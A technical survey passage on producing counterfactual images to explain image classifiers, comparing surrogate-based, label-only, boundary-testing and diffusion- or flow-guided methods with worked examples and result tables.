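The linear link between a classifier's feature space and a generator requires the classifier's activations, which outsiders can rarely access. Someone who can only query the classifier's outputs can still use a generator to produce as many test images as the budget allows and record the output for each. Because the latent code of each image is already known, the codes and outputs can be used to train a surrogate that predicts the classifier's output from the code alone.

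### A straight line from a fitted surrogate

Logistic regression is the plainest surrogate. One draws random codes $w$, generates the image $G(w)$ for each, records the classifier's answer and fits

$$\tilde f(w)=\sigma(\alpha\cdot w+\beta),\qquad \sigma(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

where $\alpha$ contains one weight per latent number and $\beta$ is a constant. The surrogate's boundary is the flat surface where $\alpha\cdot w+\beta=0$, and the shortest way there from any code runs along $\alpha$. Putting $w+\lambda\alpha$ into that equation and solving for $\lambda$ gives

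$$\lambda^*=-\frac{\alpha\cdot w+\beta}{\lVert\alpha\rVert^2}$$

Suppose the code has two numbers, the fit gives $\alpha=(3,4)$ and $\beta=-1$, and the source image has the code $(-1,0)$. Then $\alpha\cdot w+\beta=-4$, so the surrogate gives the target class a probability of 0.018. Since $\lVert\alpha\rVert^2=25$, $\lambda^*=4/25=0.16$. The code moves by $(0.48,0.64)$, a distance of 0.8, to $(-0.52,0.64)$, where the surrogate's probability is 0.5.

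The real classifier's output at $\lambda^*$ may differ from the surrogate's, because the real boundary is usually curved in the latent space, while the regression fits one flat surface to codes from all over that space. One therefore generates images at several values of $\lambda$ and sends them to the real classifier. If it returns the source class at 0.20 and the target class at 0.24, the true crossing lies between the two, and bisection halves the gap with each query. If the class never changes, the direction has failed for this image, which the picture at $\lambda^*$ and the surrogate's probability alone would not reveal.

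### Knee X-rays and lymph nodes

Schutte and colleagues used this method on two medical classifiers. One was a ResNet-50 that detects knee osteoarthritis, trained on 20,123 X-rays from a long-term patient study. Doctors grade the disease from 0 to 4, and the team grouped grades 0 and 1 (none or doubtful) separately from grades 2 to 4 (mild to severe). They trained a StyleGAN2 on the X-rays, fitted the regression in W and moved each patient's code along $\alpha$.

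Schutte and colleagues show a sequence in which the space between the bones narrows and bony spurs appear as the predicted severity rises. A heatmap made from the classifier's gradients had shown only which part of the joint mattered. The patient's real X-rays from 12, 24 and 72 months later show a similar development, so the researchers consider the direction biologically plausible. Three radiologists who tried to tell real X-rays from synthetic ones were right 58% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

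These checks are better evidence that the images are realistic than that they explain the classifier's decisions. Narrowing and spurs tend to develop together in real knees, so a generator trained on such knees may produce both even if the classifier responds to only one. The comparison with later X-rays covers only one patient.

The second classifier detects tumour cells in small images of lymph-node tissue, from a dataset of 224,166. As the tumour probability rose, tumour cells appeared and lymphocytes, a type of immune cell, disappeared. Starting from an image with a tumour and lowering the probability had the opposite effect. The heatmap did not help here because the relevant cells were spread over the whole image.

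Schutte and colleagues report the AUC of each classifier and surrogate, which is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 50%. For knees, the classifier reached 89% and the surrogate 80%. For tissue, the classifier reached 92% and the surrogate 95%. A regression on 512 numbers is unlikely to detect tumours better than the network it imitates, so the surrogates' AUCs probably measure agreement with the classifiers' own answers. If so, the knee surrogate ranks one pair in five in the wrong order, and querying the real classifier along the path is essential. They do not report a flip rate.

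The tissue surrogate fits better, with an AUC of 95% on generated images, but its starting points are worse because the encoder reconstructed real tissue images poorly.

### Surrogates that bend the path

Wang, Yu and Fritz (2020), in *Hijack-GAN*, set out to show that outsiders can steer a published image generator through queries alone. They replace the regression with a small neural network $P$ and recompute its gradient at every step:

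$$z_{k+1}=z_k-\eta\,\frac{\nabla P(z_k)}{\lVert\nabla P(z_k)\rVert}$$

With logistic regression, the gradient points the same way everywhere. The network's gradient changes from place to place, so the path can curve.

Curved paths found by searching StyleGAN's Z space, which is less orderly than W, changed most of the seven target attributes faster than the straight lines of an earlier method, InterfaceGAN. The comparison used 2,500 paths per attribute, and the advantage was largest for rare attributes such as pale skin and blond hair. With PGGAN, an older generator, the two methods performed similarly on eyeglasses and gender.

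The training set for each attribute contained 100,000 positive and 100,000 negative images, so the method requires many queries for rare classes. If one generated face in 50 is bald, finding 100,000 bald faces takes about five million queries. Wang and colleagues also discarded every image that the classifier labelled with a confidence below 0.9. This gives cleaner training data for editing faces, but it removes the images closest to the boundary, where the surrogate must be most accurate if it is used to explain the classifier.

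The method can also hold other attributes fixed by looking for the direction that raises the target attribute fastest among those that leave the surrogate's other outputs unchanged. In the example with $\alpha=(3,4)$, suppose a surrogate for age has the weights $(1,0)$. Only moving along $(0,1)$ leaves its output unchanged, and the code then has to move 1.0 instead of 0.8 to reach the boundary. This constraint is useful for retouching a portrait, but it can hide part of an explanation, because age stays fixed even if the classifier relies on it.

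Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, skip the path altogether. They train a network called a shift predictor, which takes a StyleGAN2 code and a list of desired attributes and returns a new code in one pass. Its training loss penalises wrong attributes in the new picture and distance from the old code. They then send the old and new pictures to the classifier under examination, which in their experiment labels faces as attractive or unattractive, and compute two scores:

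- The sufficiency of an attribute is the share of faces labelled unattractive that become "attractive" when the attribute changes.
- Its necessity is the share of faces labelled attractive that lose the label when the attribute changes.

Across 200 generated faces and six attributes, adding make-up, youth or blond hair was most often sufficient. As a check, Alipour and colleagues replaced the classifier with a logistic regression whose weights they could read, and the attributes with large weights also got high scores. The scores treat the attributes as independent, but the shift predictor often changes several at once, which the paper acknowledges as a drawback. A high score for make-up may therefore be partly due to youth.

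The training algorithm as printed needs the gradients of an attribute classifier and of the generator, although the paper calls its classifier a black box. In the experiment, the team used its own attribute classifier, and the attractiveness classifier only had to label the pictures. Labeling them comes to about 2,600 queries for six attributes changed in two directions. Training the shift predictor directly on someone else's classifier would require that classifier's gradients.

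### One direction for a whole dataset

Sobieski and Biecek (2024), in *Global Counterfactual Directions*, fit their surrogate around a single image and then apply the result to thousands of others. They search over the 512-number vector of a diffusion autoencoder and proceed as follows:

1. Encode one source image, keep its noise map fixed, and add random shifts to its vector.
2. Decode each shifted vector, and record the classifier's score and the LPIPS distance from the source.
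3. Train a small network with five layers to predict both values from the vector.
4. Take the network's gradient at the source vector. Its negative is the direction that should lower the combined loss, score plus distance, most steeply.
5. For any other image, try 128 evenly spaced steps along that direction and keep the picture with the lowest loss.

The loss was already close to its minimum with 1,024 shifted images, and it stopped improving at about 8,000. Each further image then takes 128 queries. Decoding the candidates takes more computation than classifying them, because each one requires 250 passes through the denoising network, or 32,000 passes for the 128 candidates for one image.

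On CelebA-HQ portraits, a single direction flipped 96.0% of an age classifier's predictions and 97.5% of a smile classifier's. DiME and ACE, two diffusion methods with access to the classifier's gradients, flipped between 95% and 97%. On chest X-rays, the flip rate was about 90% for fluid around the lung, lung opacity and medical devices, but only 75% for lung lesions and 78% for collapsed lung tissue.

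The flip rate barely depended on the source image. Directions from five faces flipped 96.4% of age predictions on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But the five directions changed the faces in visibly different ways, such as around the eyes and chin. Two analysts who started from different faces could therefore report similar flip rates but give different accounts of what the classifier responds to.

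To get several explanations, Sobieski and Biecek also compute the directions in which the surrogate's loss has the greatest curvature. These usually flip fewer predictions than the gradient direction, but for collapsed lung tissue one of them flipped 99%, so the gradient at a single image isn't always the best direction to follow.

Another result is a reason for caution about flip rates. Sobieski and Biecek edited ImageNet photographs with an autoencoder trained only on celebrity faces, and a ResNet-50 classified 88% of the edited banjos as acoustic guitars. The decoder had little chance to learn what guitars look like, so some of these flips may come from distortions that happen to affect the classifier. The researchers, however, regard the results as evidence that the method works outside its training data.

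The method also works with other generators, but less well. With StyleGAN-XL, the flip rate fell to 76% for age and 92% for smiles, and the images were less realistic. Sobieski and Biecek attribute this to the weaker reconstructions.

### Why labels are harder to use than scores

With scores, one can also do without a surrogate and estimate the gradient directly. A finite difference nudges one latent number $z_j$ up and down by a small amount $h$ and compares the scores:

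$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial z_j}\approx\frac{s(z+h e_j)-s(z-h e_j)}{2h}$$

where $e_j$ is a step of one unit in the $j$-th number. On the parabola from the earlier worked example, the score is $z+z^2-2$. At $z=0.5$ with $h=0.1$, the two scores are −1.04 and −1.44, and the estimate is $0.40/0.2=2$, the correct slope. With 512 latent numbers, a search of 50 steps takes 51,200 queries for one image.

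If the classifier returns only labels, the same two queries both return "source class", and the estimated slope is zero. It stays zero until the code comes within $h$ of the boundary, so until then a search can't use it to choose a direction. Rounding causes a milder form of the problem. A service that reports two decimals returns 0.00 for both 0.0003 and 0.0009, although the second is three times as large.

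Labels also make a surrogate harder to fit than scores do. If the classifier were a logistic regression on 512 latent numbers, solving 513 linear equations, one for each unrounded score, would give its 512 weights and one constant exactly. 513 labels would show only which side of the boundary each code is on, and many different directions would fit them.

Finite differences can mislead when more than one thing changes at a time. Sobieski and Biecek use them to make a heatmap of the pixels that mattered along a path of images $x^1,\dots,x^m$, from the original $x$ to a counterfactual $x'$. The value for pixel $i$ is

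$$a_i=\frac{x_i-x'_i}{m-1}\sum_{k=1}^{m-1}\frac{f(x^{k+1})-f(x^k)}{x_i^{k+1}-x_i^k}$$

A true finite difference would change pixel $i$ alone, but here all the pixels change together, so they share the same numerators. If a pixel changes by equal amounts at each step, its own changes cancel and $a_i$ equals $f(x)-f(x')$. Two such pixels get the same value even if the classifier ignores one of them. In the paper's example, the map for a smile classifier highlights the teeth and the tip of the nose and mostly leaves out the hair clip, which had also changed. By this formula, that sensible-looking contrast must come at least partly from how unevenly the pixels changed.

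### Methods that use only labels

*Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2020) presents ABELE, a method that builds a separate surrogate model around each image. ABELE encodes the image with an autoencoder and uses a genetic algorithm to produce nearby codes on both sides of the boundary. The classifier labels the decoded images, and a decision tree learns to predict those labels from the codes. The tree gives rules such as "if the third latent number is below 0.2, the label is nine". ABELE then picks the rule for another class that breaks the fewest conditions of the original image's rule, and generates images that satisfy it. Decoding points along a straight line from the original image's code to a generated image's code gives a sequence of images.

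For one handwritten nine, the images showed that a gap in the upper loop changes the label to four. The method works just as well on random forests, which combine many decision trees and have no useful gradients. But Guidotti and colleagues tested it only on images of at most 32 by 32 pixels, with latent codes of 4 to 16 numbers. A decision tree that splits on one latent number at a time would probably need many more examples if the codes had 512 numbers.

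TIME, the method of Jeanneret and colleagues, needs only the classifier's labels, even for much larger images, because it learns from a whole collection of images instead of one neighbourhood. The classifier first labels its own training images. TIME then adjusts its text embeddings until a prompt containing them helps Stable Diffusion remove noise from those images. It trains the embedding for each class only on images with that predicted label.

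To change a portrait, the method adds noise to it step by step under the prompt for its current class, stops partway, and removes the noise under the prompt for the target class. At each step it combines two noise predictions:

$$\epsilon=(1+g)\,\epsilon_{\text{target}}-g\,\epsilon_{\text{source}}$$

The weight $g$ pushes the picture towards the target class and away from the source class. The classifier isn't used again until it labels the finished picture.

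This method queries the classifier once per training image and at most four times per portrait, once for each strength setting. It flipped 97.1% of smile predictions and 89.9% of age predictions on CelebA-HQ, taking up to 45 seconds per image, compared with 62 seconds for ACE and 163 for DiME. In a test on 1,000 faces, raising the strength from the weakest setting to the strongest increased the share of flipped predictions from 30% to 95%, but lowered the similarity between the old and new faces from 0.90 to 0.63, where 1 means identical.

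Street scenes were much harder. For a classifier that decides whether a car should stop or drive on, TIME reached a flip rate of 82%, while ACE reached 99.9%. TIME also tended to redraw the entire scene. Jeanneret and colleagues still found some of the pictures useful, including one where the red lights vanished and motion blur appeared as the answer changed from "stop" to "move". A class embedding summarizes everything that images with the same label have in common, so it may well include features the classifier ignores.

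Sobieski and Biecek report better results than TIME on six of eight measures for each CelebA-HQ task. Their method has an advantage because it uses the classifier's scores. It also needs only one image to find its direction, whereas TIME needs a large collection of images similar to the classifier's training data.

### Searching for the boundary to test software

Software engineers look for boundary images for another reason: programs often fail at the edges between cases. Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, present a tool called Mimicry that evolves such images with StyleGAN. It starts from a generated image, so no encoding is necessary, and takes the classifier's second most probable class as its target. It then generates an example of that class and mixes the two codes layer by layer:

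$$w'_l=\kappa_l\,w_{0,l}+(1-\kappa_l)\,w_{g,l}$$

where $w_0$ is the source code, $w_g$ the target code and $\kappa_l$ the weight for layer $l$. Early layers mostly control shape and late ones colour, so the tool can, for example, keep a car's outline and borrow a truck's colours.

An evolutionary algorithm searches for the weights. It starts with random sets of weights, generates an image from each, keeps the sets that work best, and combines or alters them to produce new ones. It mainly tries to minimise $|p_1-p_2|/(p_1+p_2)$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of the source class and its closest rival. For example, probabilities of 0.50 and 0.40 give 0.11, and equal probabilities give zero. The search needs the classifier's probabilities but not its gradients, and nothing has to be fitted to each classifier. A second objective favours unusual sets of weights, which keeps the search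 from settling too early.

Each boundary image had a budget of 15,000 queries and took about 80 seconds to generate for small images and 413 seconds for ImageNet. Mimicry got closer to equal probabilities for the two classes than two earlier tools, and the gap grew on more complex images. But people sometimes saw neither intended class in images that lay on the classifier's boundary. About 20 people per dataset named every class they could recognise in the images. For handwritten digits, they recognised one of the two intended classes in 88% of ratings. For ImageNet this fell to 25%, slightly below the 31% for Sinvad, an older tool that mainly blurs its images.

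To produce explanations, the tool would also need a fixed target class, since its target can change during the search. But weights per layer are attractive for this purpose, because searching over a few weights leaves less room for adversarial changes than searching over every latent number.

*Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) builds on Mimicry and studies truncation, which pulls latent codes towards the average, making images more realistic but less varied. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) moves each source image's latent code towards those of examples from several other classes. Across five datasets and ten classifiers, its method exposed more faults than earlier latent-space tools under the same testing limits, and many of its images stayed close to their sources.

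### What the queries cost, and where the field stands

| Method | Access to the examined classifier | Fitted for each classifier | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schutte and colleagues | Label or score | Logistic regression | Not stated |
| Wang and colleagues | Score | Neural network | More than 200,000 per attribute |
| Alipour and colleagues | Label, if a separate attribute classifier supplies gradients | Nothing | About 2,600 for 200 images |
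| Sobieski and Biecek | Score | Neural network around one image | 1,000 to 8,000 once, then 128 per image |
| Guidotti and colleagues | Label | Decision tree for each image | One per neighbouring code |
| Jeanneret and colleagues | Label | Text embeddings | One per training image, then up to 4 per image |
| Weißl and colleagues | Score | Nothing | Up to 15,000 per boundary image |

Which method needs the fewest queries depends on how many images need explaining. For a single image, Sobieski and Biecek's shared direction takes about 8,300 queries with the larger training set, and Mimicry's budget is less than twice that. For 1,000 images, the shared direction takes about 136,000 queries in total, while separate evolutionary searches could take 15 million and finite differences with 50 steps per image about 51 million. The shared direction needs fewer queries because it relies on the assumption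 that what flips one image will flip the others.

Most new methods for explaining image classifiers still use gradients. *MaskDiME* (2026) uses them to choose which parts of a picture to change. *FiRe* (2026) treats gradient-guided diffusion as the main line of work and puts TIME in a separate group of methods that rely on extra conditioning or supervision. *LeapFactual* (2025) trains a flow model on the classifier's predictions instead of using gradients, but the computation needed for training rises steeply with the size of the latent space.

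The recent method most similar to the logistic regression is Bender and Morik's linear probe. If the edit follows the probe's weights, their formula moves the code exactly twice as far as $\lambda^*$ would, which leaves some margin for errors in the surrogate.

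## How do diffusion and flow models change the search?

Most recent gradient-based methods for counterfactual images use a diffusion or flow model as their generator. With a GAN, the search changes a single latent code, and every value of that code produces a finished image. Diffusion and flow models build an image over many steps, so a search can add noise to the source image and then steer the denoising steps.

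### Adding noise part of the way

Let $z_0$ be the encoded source and $\epsilon$ random noise. A rectified flow model, the kind with nearly straight paths, mixes the two as

$$z_t=(1-t)\,z_0+t\,\epsilon$$

where $t$ runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise). Diffusion models use the weights $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ and $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ instead. Starting from pure noise would lose the source, so these methods start partway, for example at $t=0.4$. Noise hides fine detail before it hides large shapes. The pose and layout therefore survive, while the model has to redraw small features and textures.

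The model then removes the noise in small steps. At each step, the method

1. predicts the velocity (or, in a diffusion model, the noise) at the current state,
2. uses the prediction to estimate the finished picture,
3. runs the classifier on that estimate and computes the gradient of the loss for the target class, and
4. takes the denoising step, shifted in the direction that lowers this loss.

Even without the shift in step 4, the model would redraw the source with slightly different details. Some of the change between the source and the final picture therefore comes from the redrawing rather than the classifier. This part can be measured by running the model with the same noise and no guidance.

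### Why the classifier needs a clean estimate

A classifier trained on clean photographs is unreliable on heavily noised ones, and in a latent diffusion model the noisy state isn't a picture. The gradients of a second classifier trained on noisy images would explain that classifier, not the original. DiME, which Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie introduced in 2022, before TIME, instead completes the denoising at every step and applies the original classifier to the result. If a run starts 60 steps from the end, this takes $60+59+\dots+1=1{,}830$ passes through the denoising network instead of 60.

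FastDiME (2024) and most later methods estimate the clean result in one step. A rectified flow model learns to predict the velocity $v=\epsilon-z_0$, and putting this into the mixing formula gives

$$\hat z_0=z_t-t\,v$$

For a diffusion model that predicts the noise $\hat\epsilon$, the corresponding estimate is

$$\hat z_0=\frac{z_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

Suppose one latent number is 2, its noise is −1 and $t=0.4$. The noisy value is $0.6\times2-0.4=0.8$, the true velocity is −3, and the formula returns $0.8+1.2=2$. But the model receives only the 0.8, which many combinations of clean value and noise could have produced. It predicts their average velocity, so the formula returns the average of all the clean values that fit. If half the faces that fit are smiling and half are not, the estimate shows a blurred mouth. The estimate becomes sharper as $t$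 falls.

*MaskDiME* tests this shortcut on a smile classifier for CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. DiME flipped 97.2% of the predictions with an FID of 3.17. Replacing full denoising with the one-step estimate lowered the flip rate to 55.2% and raised the FID to 95.8. Making the guidance eight times as strong raised the flip rate to 100%, but the FID was still 15.9. The FID fell to 0.71 only when the method also confined the edits to the pixels with the largest classifier gradients, reselecting them at each step.

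DiME and MaskDiME take a second shortcut by computing the gradient at the clean picture and dividing it by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, which treats the predicted noise as fixed. This leaves out the generator's Jacobian, which in a GAN search filters out pixel patterns that the generator can't produce. The remaining denoising steps have to remove those patterns, and the last few steps change too little to do so reliably. This may be one reason guided diffusion still produces adversarial examples.

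### How much noise and how much guidance

Adding more noise gives the model more freedom to change the picture but preserves less of the source. *CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) and *FiRe* both tested this on smiles in CelebA-HQ, a higher-quality set of celebrity faces. CLEAR denoises step by step in the latent space of an autoencoder, while FiRe works on pixels and keeps the noise level fixed. CLEAR measures time from noise to image, so the table converts its settings to the convention used here.

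| Starting noise $t$ | Flip rate, CLEAR / FiRe | FID, CLEAR / FiRe | Attributes changed, CLEAR / FiRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 86.4% / 87.3% | 3.40 / 5.37 | 1.42 / 3.16 |
| 0.4 | 99.6% / 99.9% | 2.18 / 1.98 | 1.30 / 1.22 |
| 0.6 | 99.9% / 99.9% | 5.42 / 8.14 | 3.27 / 1.78 |

The loss of realism at 0.6 is expected. More surprisingly, both methods changed more attributes at 0.2 than at 0.4. With so little noise, the model may be unable to redraw the mouth, so the guidance leaves artefacts instead. Both teams also tuned their other settings around 0.4, which favours that value.

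Guidance strength involves a similar tradeoff. Raising CLEAR's maximum guidance strength from 4 to 8 increased the flip rate from 93.5% to 99.6% and hardly affected the FID. Raising it to 12 added only 0.1 percentage points to the flip rate, but raised the FID to 5.82 and the number of changed attributes from 1.30 to 3.40.

### A denoising run is not a path between classes

Saving the clean estimate at every denoising step gives a row of pictures that ends in the target class. The row runs from a blurred picture to a sharp one, although it can look like a transformation of the source photograph. The early frames are averages over many possible images, and none of them is that photograph. If the classifier's answer changes between frames 12 and 13, the crossing marks a step in the denoising process, and its cause may be a new feature or simply a sharper picture.

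A sequence that crosses the decision boundary needs finished pictures at different stages of the move from the source class to the target class. There are three ways to produce such a sequence.

The first is to sweep the guidance strength, keeping the source and all the random noise fixed and repeating the whole run at strengths of 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each run gives one frame, and bisection on the strength locates the crossing. DiME, FastDiME, MaskDiME, CLEAR and the latent methods LDCE and SCE-LITE-HQ, described below, all allow this, but a single run of any of them gives only the endpoint. The frame at zero guidance is the model's redrawing of the source, so the source itself should be shown beside it. Masks can cause sudden jumps between frames, because a small change in strength may move a pixel into or out of the editable region.

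Interpolation needs only the two endpoint images. Decoding points on a straight line between their clean latents tends to give a cross-fade, because each position in the latent grid describes one patch of the picture. Adding noise to the blended latents and denoising them can fix this if both ends receive the same noise. Independent noises partly cancel when blended, so the noise at the midpoint is weaker than the model expects by a factor of $\sqrt2$. DiDAE and Global Counterfactual Directions instead interpolate by moving an image's summary vector while keeping its noise map fixed.

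The third way is to make a series of edits, each starting from the result of the last. ACE, which followed DiME in 2023, adds the same level of noise to the current picture in every round and then removes it. *FiRe* adds noise only once, to $t=0.4$, and then repeatedly adjusts that noisy state. After each adjustment, a network trained to remove all the noise in one pass produces a finished picture for the classifier. The process stops when the target class reaches a probability of 0.85, or after 15 rounds.

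More than 99% of FiRe's successful runs stop within ten rounds, so a typical sequence would have at most about ten frames after the source. These frames are comparable because they all come from the same noise level, but they aren't evenly spaced, since the method changes its guidance strength from round to round. The first frame also combines an edit with the generator's redrawing of the editable region.

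In FiRe's ablation, staying at one noise level also appears to improve the result. Without masks, 15 guided steps of ordinary denoising flipped 90.3% of smile predictions, with an FID of 31.5. Fifteen rounds at a fixed noise level with the same network flipped 95.2%, with an FID of 19.1.

### From one model per dataset to general models

DiME, ACE and FastDiME rely on a diffusion model trained on the same kind of images as the classifier. MaskDiME reuses such models without any new training. FiRe needs a new network for each dataset, and training each one took between 8.5 and 20.4 hours on four graphics processors.

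In *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, Schrodi, Farid and colleagues replaced the specialised model with Stable Diffusion. Their method, LDCE, adds noise to the source image's latent and guides the denoising with the classifier's gradients. The text version needs no training for a new dataset or classifier, but users still have to tune a few settings on example images. They used it on ImageNet, faces, pets and flowers.

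The general model produces somewhat less realistic images. On ImageNet, the text version had an FID of 21.0, compared with 14.0 for a version built on a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, though their flip rates were almost equal at 84.4% and 83.1%. Schrodi and colleagues also warn that general models may do badly on specialised images such as biomedical ones.

### LDCE's consensus filter

Early versions of LDCE produced blurred and unrealistic pictures, so Schrodi and colleagues added a filter for the classifier's gradients. A text-conditional diffusion model can predict the noise twice, once with a prompt for the target class and once without. The difference between the predictions gives a direction towards pictures that look more like that class according to the generator. LDCE compares this direction with the classifier's gradient at each position of the latent grid and sets the gradient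 to zero where the angle between them exceeds a threshold.

| Version of LDCE | FID without / with filter | Flip rate without / with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet | 21.7 / 14.0 | 98.4% / 83.1% |
| Text prompts | 38.0 / 21.0 | 98.5% / 84.4% |

Some of the lost flips were probably adversarial, but others may have shown something real about the classifier. If a classifier had learned that a copyright tag indicates a smile, a prompt for a smiling face would give little reason to add a tag, so the filter could remove the part of the gradient that would reveal the mistake. Schrodi and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can suppress the classifier's signal, and suggest generating several counterfactuals from different random noise because a feature suppressed in one may appear in another.

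They consider suppression less harmful than the problem they found in DVCE, an earlier diffusion method that corrects the classifier's gradient with a second, adversarially robust classifier. When they removed the classifier under examination and kept only the robust one, the pictures looked much the same, so in those examples the pictures reveal little about the classifier they were supposed to explain. LDCE's filter can remove parts of the classifier's gradient, but it doesn't add features from another model.

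### Splitting the guidance in CLEAR

CLEAR compares the classifier's push $u$ with the flow model's velocity $v$, the direction in which the model is already moving the latent. If the two point in broadly the same direction, or at right angles, CLEAR keeps the whole push. Otherwise it splits $u$ into a part $u_\parallel$ that directly opposes $v$ and a part $u_\perp$ at right angles to it, and weakens only the opposing part:

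$$\hat u=u_\perp+(1-\beta)\,u_\parallel,\qquad \beta=\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{-\cos(u,v)}{0.5}\right)$$

Take $v=(1,0)$ and $u=(-1,2)$. The part of $u$ that opposes $v$ is $(-1,0)$, the cosine between $u$ and $v$ is −0.447, and $\beta=0.894$. CLEAR changes $u$ to $(-0.106,\,2)$, which keeps the sideways part and removes most of the opposing part. It then limits the guidance to at most the length of $v$.

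For smiles on CelebA-HQ, adding the whole push gave a flip rate of 99.7% and an FID of 4.47. Always removing the opposing part gave 95.6% and 3.66, while CLEAR's rule gave 99.6% and 2.18.

The size of this improvement is hard to explain. Zeng and colleagues report that CLEAR kept 83% to 89% of the opposing part. If those figures are averages over the steps where the two directions conflicted, the typical cosine between them was only about −0.07, so they were almost at right angles. The correction would then remove only around 1% of the push at a typical step. Perhaps a few steps with strong conflict account for most of the benefit. The results don't report variation between runs, so chance may also have contributed.

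CLEAR also limits where the picture can change. At each step, it computes a heatmap of the regions that matter most for the target class and guides only the strongest region. At the end, it copies the original pixels back everywhere outside that region, which removes the autoencoder's reconstruction error there. Without this copying, the FID rose from 2.18 to 3.52.

The user has to choose the size of the region. Zeng and colleagues set it to 5% of the pixels for smiles, 12% for age and 30% for ImageNet. These are sensible guesses about where the relevant features lie, but they restrict what the explanation can show. A smile classifier that relied on both the mouth and the background might appear to rely only on the mouth. Zeng and colleagues note that preserving the pixels outside the region exactly doesn't show that the region was the right one.

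### Smoothing the classifier

*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) handles bad gradients differently. Its method, SCE, which was the main comparison for DiDAE in the earlier tests, trains a surrogate that imitates the classifier but responds more smoothly to small changes. The training uses blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels, targets slightly below full certainty, and images altered to fool the surrogate.

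SCE starts from the source image. In each round, it adds noise, removes it with a diffusion model, and updates the image by passing the surrogate's gradient back through the whole denoising chain. It then restores the original pixels in areas that don't need to change and stops as soon as the original classifier's prediction flips. The successive images form a path from one class to the other. To find a second explanation, SCE runs again and blocks the changes it made the first time.

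In a test with synthetic squares, SCE flipped every prediction, and 96% of the flips transferred to a separately trained imitation of the classifier. Without the smoother surrogate classifier, SCE flipped only 2% of predictions. Without the diffusion model, it flipped 48.5%, and only 41% of those flips transferred. SCE therefore needed both components to work well on this task.

SCE needs a diffusion model trained on each dataset. Zeid and Bender's SCE-LITE-HQ instead guides Stable Diffusion 3 or PathLDM with the one-step estimate, but it still trains a surrogate for each classifier. At each step, it restores the source's latent wherever the current estimate hardly differs from the source. For a second counterfactual, it is meant to block changes in the areas that the first one changed. The printed formula instead restores the areas that the first one left alone, so its inequality is probably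 the wrong way round.

Zeid and Bender also tested how much the surrogate matters. On a blond-hair classifier, 44% of flips transferred when they used the classifier's own gradients and 87% when they used the surrogate's. SmoothGrad, which averages the original gradients over several noisy copies of the image, reached 80% without training a second network. It is a useful alternative for someone who can't train a surrogate, although it produced a transferable flip for 56% of all images, compared with 72% for the surrogate.

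SCE-LITE-HQ can edit faces at 1024 by 1024 pixels. In one example, eye colour changes along with hair colour. Zeid and Bender say FastDiME's lower resolution hides this detail. The picture alone doesn't show whether the classifier uses eye colour or Stable Diffusion tends to give blond people blue eyes. The large images are also only examples, and the numerical results for faces come from 128 by 128 pixel images, well below the size Stable Diffusion 3 was designed for.

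### The learned boundary and the true one

A classifier's boundary between two classes may not be where people would draw it. A search that stops at the classifier's boundary may turn an 8 into an image that the classifier labels a 6 but that still looks like an 8. *LeapFactual* treats this as a defect of ordinary counterfactuals and offers a way to search past the classifier's boundary.

LeapFactual uses a flow model to connect the latent codes of an existing VAE or GAN, which still generates the images, with random noise. It trains the flow with the classifier's labels, so that the noise keeps an image's style while the label supplies the class. To change a digit, it runs the flow towards noise under the current label, which removes information about the class, and then back under the target label.

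A single full-length leap replaces the class completely. LeapFactual instead takes many short leaps, often a tenth of full length, each of which blends in a little of the target class. After every leap, it decodes the result and runs the classifier on it. This produces a sequence of images from one class to the other and reveals any third class along the way, without using the classifier's gradients.

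On handwritten digits with the same VAE, LeapFactual reached the target class for 98.7% of images, compared with 82.8% for a gradient search. On StyleGAN3 faces classified by CLIP, its success rate rose from 71% after 5 leaps to 99% after 20, while the LPIPS distance from the source image grew only from 0.149 to 0.180.

To move images past the classifier's boundary, the method makes the return leg slightly longer than the outward leg, so each leap adds a little more of the target class. An experiment tested the effect on galaxy photographs, using a weak classifier trained on 20% of the images and a strong one trained on all of them. The counterfactuals explained the weak classifier, and the strong one served as a stand-in for the ground truth.

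| Counterfactuals | Weak classifier sees target class | Strong classifier sees target class | LPIPS from source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 47% | 0.065 |
| After 25 extra leaps | 96% | 82% | 0.132 |

The strong classifier was right about 85% of the time, so its boundary only approximates the true one. Even so, more than half of the ordinary counterfactuals reached the target class under one classifier but not the other.

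Which version is better depends on its purpose. Adding the ordinary counterfactuals to the weak classifier's training data lowered its accuracy from 81.1% to 79.7%, while adding the extended ones, which the paper calls "reliable", raised it to 82.4%. The ordinary ones are more informative for explaining the weak classifier, because they show how small a change is enough to flip its prediction. The extra leaps add features that make a galaxy typical of its class, whether or not this classifier's prediction depends on them. Showing both images, and marking where the prediction flips, would let readers tell these added features from the changes that flipped it.

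### What each method needs

| Method | Trained for each kind of image | Trained for each classifier | Class-to-class sequence from one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiME, FastDiME | Diffusion model | Nothing | No |
| ACE | Diffusion model | Nothing | Yes, before a final retouching step |
| MaskDiME | Nothing new, but it reuses DiME's models | Nothing | No |
| FiRe | One-pass denoising network | Nothing | Yes |
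| LDCE with text prompts | Nothing | Nothing | No |
| SCE | Diffusion model | Smoothed surrogate | Yes |
| SCE-LITE-HQ | Nothing, if a suitable public model exists | Smoothed surrogate | No |
| LeapFactual | VAE or GAN, unless one exists | Flow model | Yes |
| CLEAR | Nothing, but it uses separate public models for faces and ImageNet | Nothing | No |

LeapFactual's flow took about 80 seconds to train for the digits, two hours for the galaxies and 22 hours for the StyleGAN3 faces. No method that skips training gives a class-to-class sequence in a single run. Repeating CLEAR or LDCE at several guidance strengths gives a sequence without training, but it takes one run per frame.

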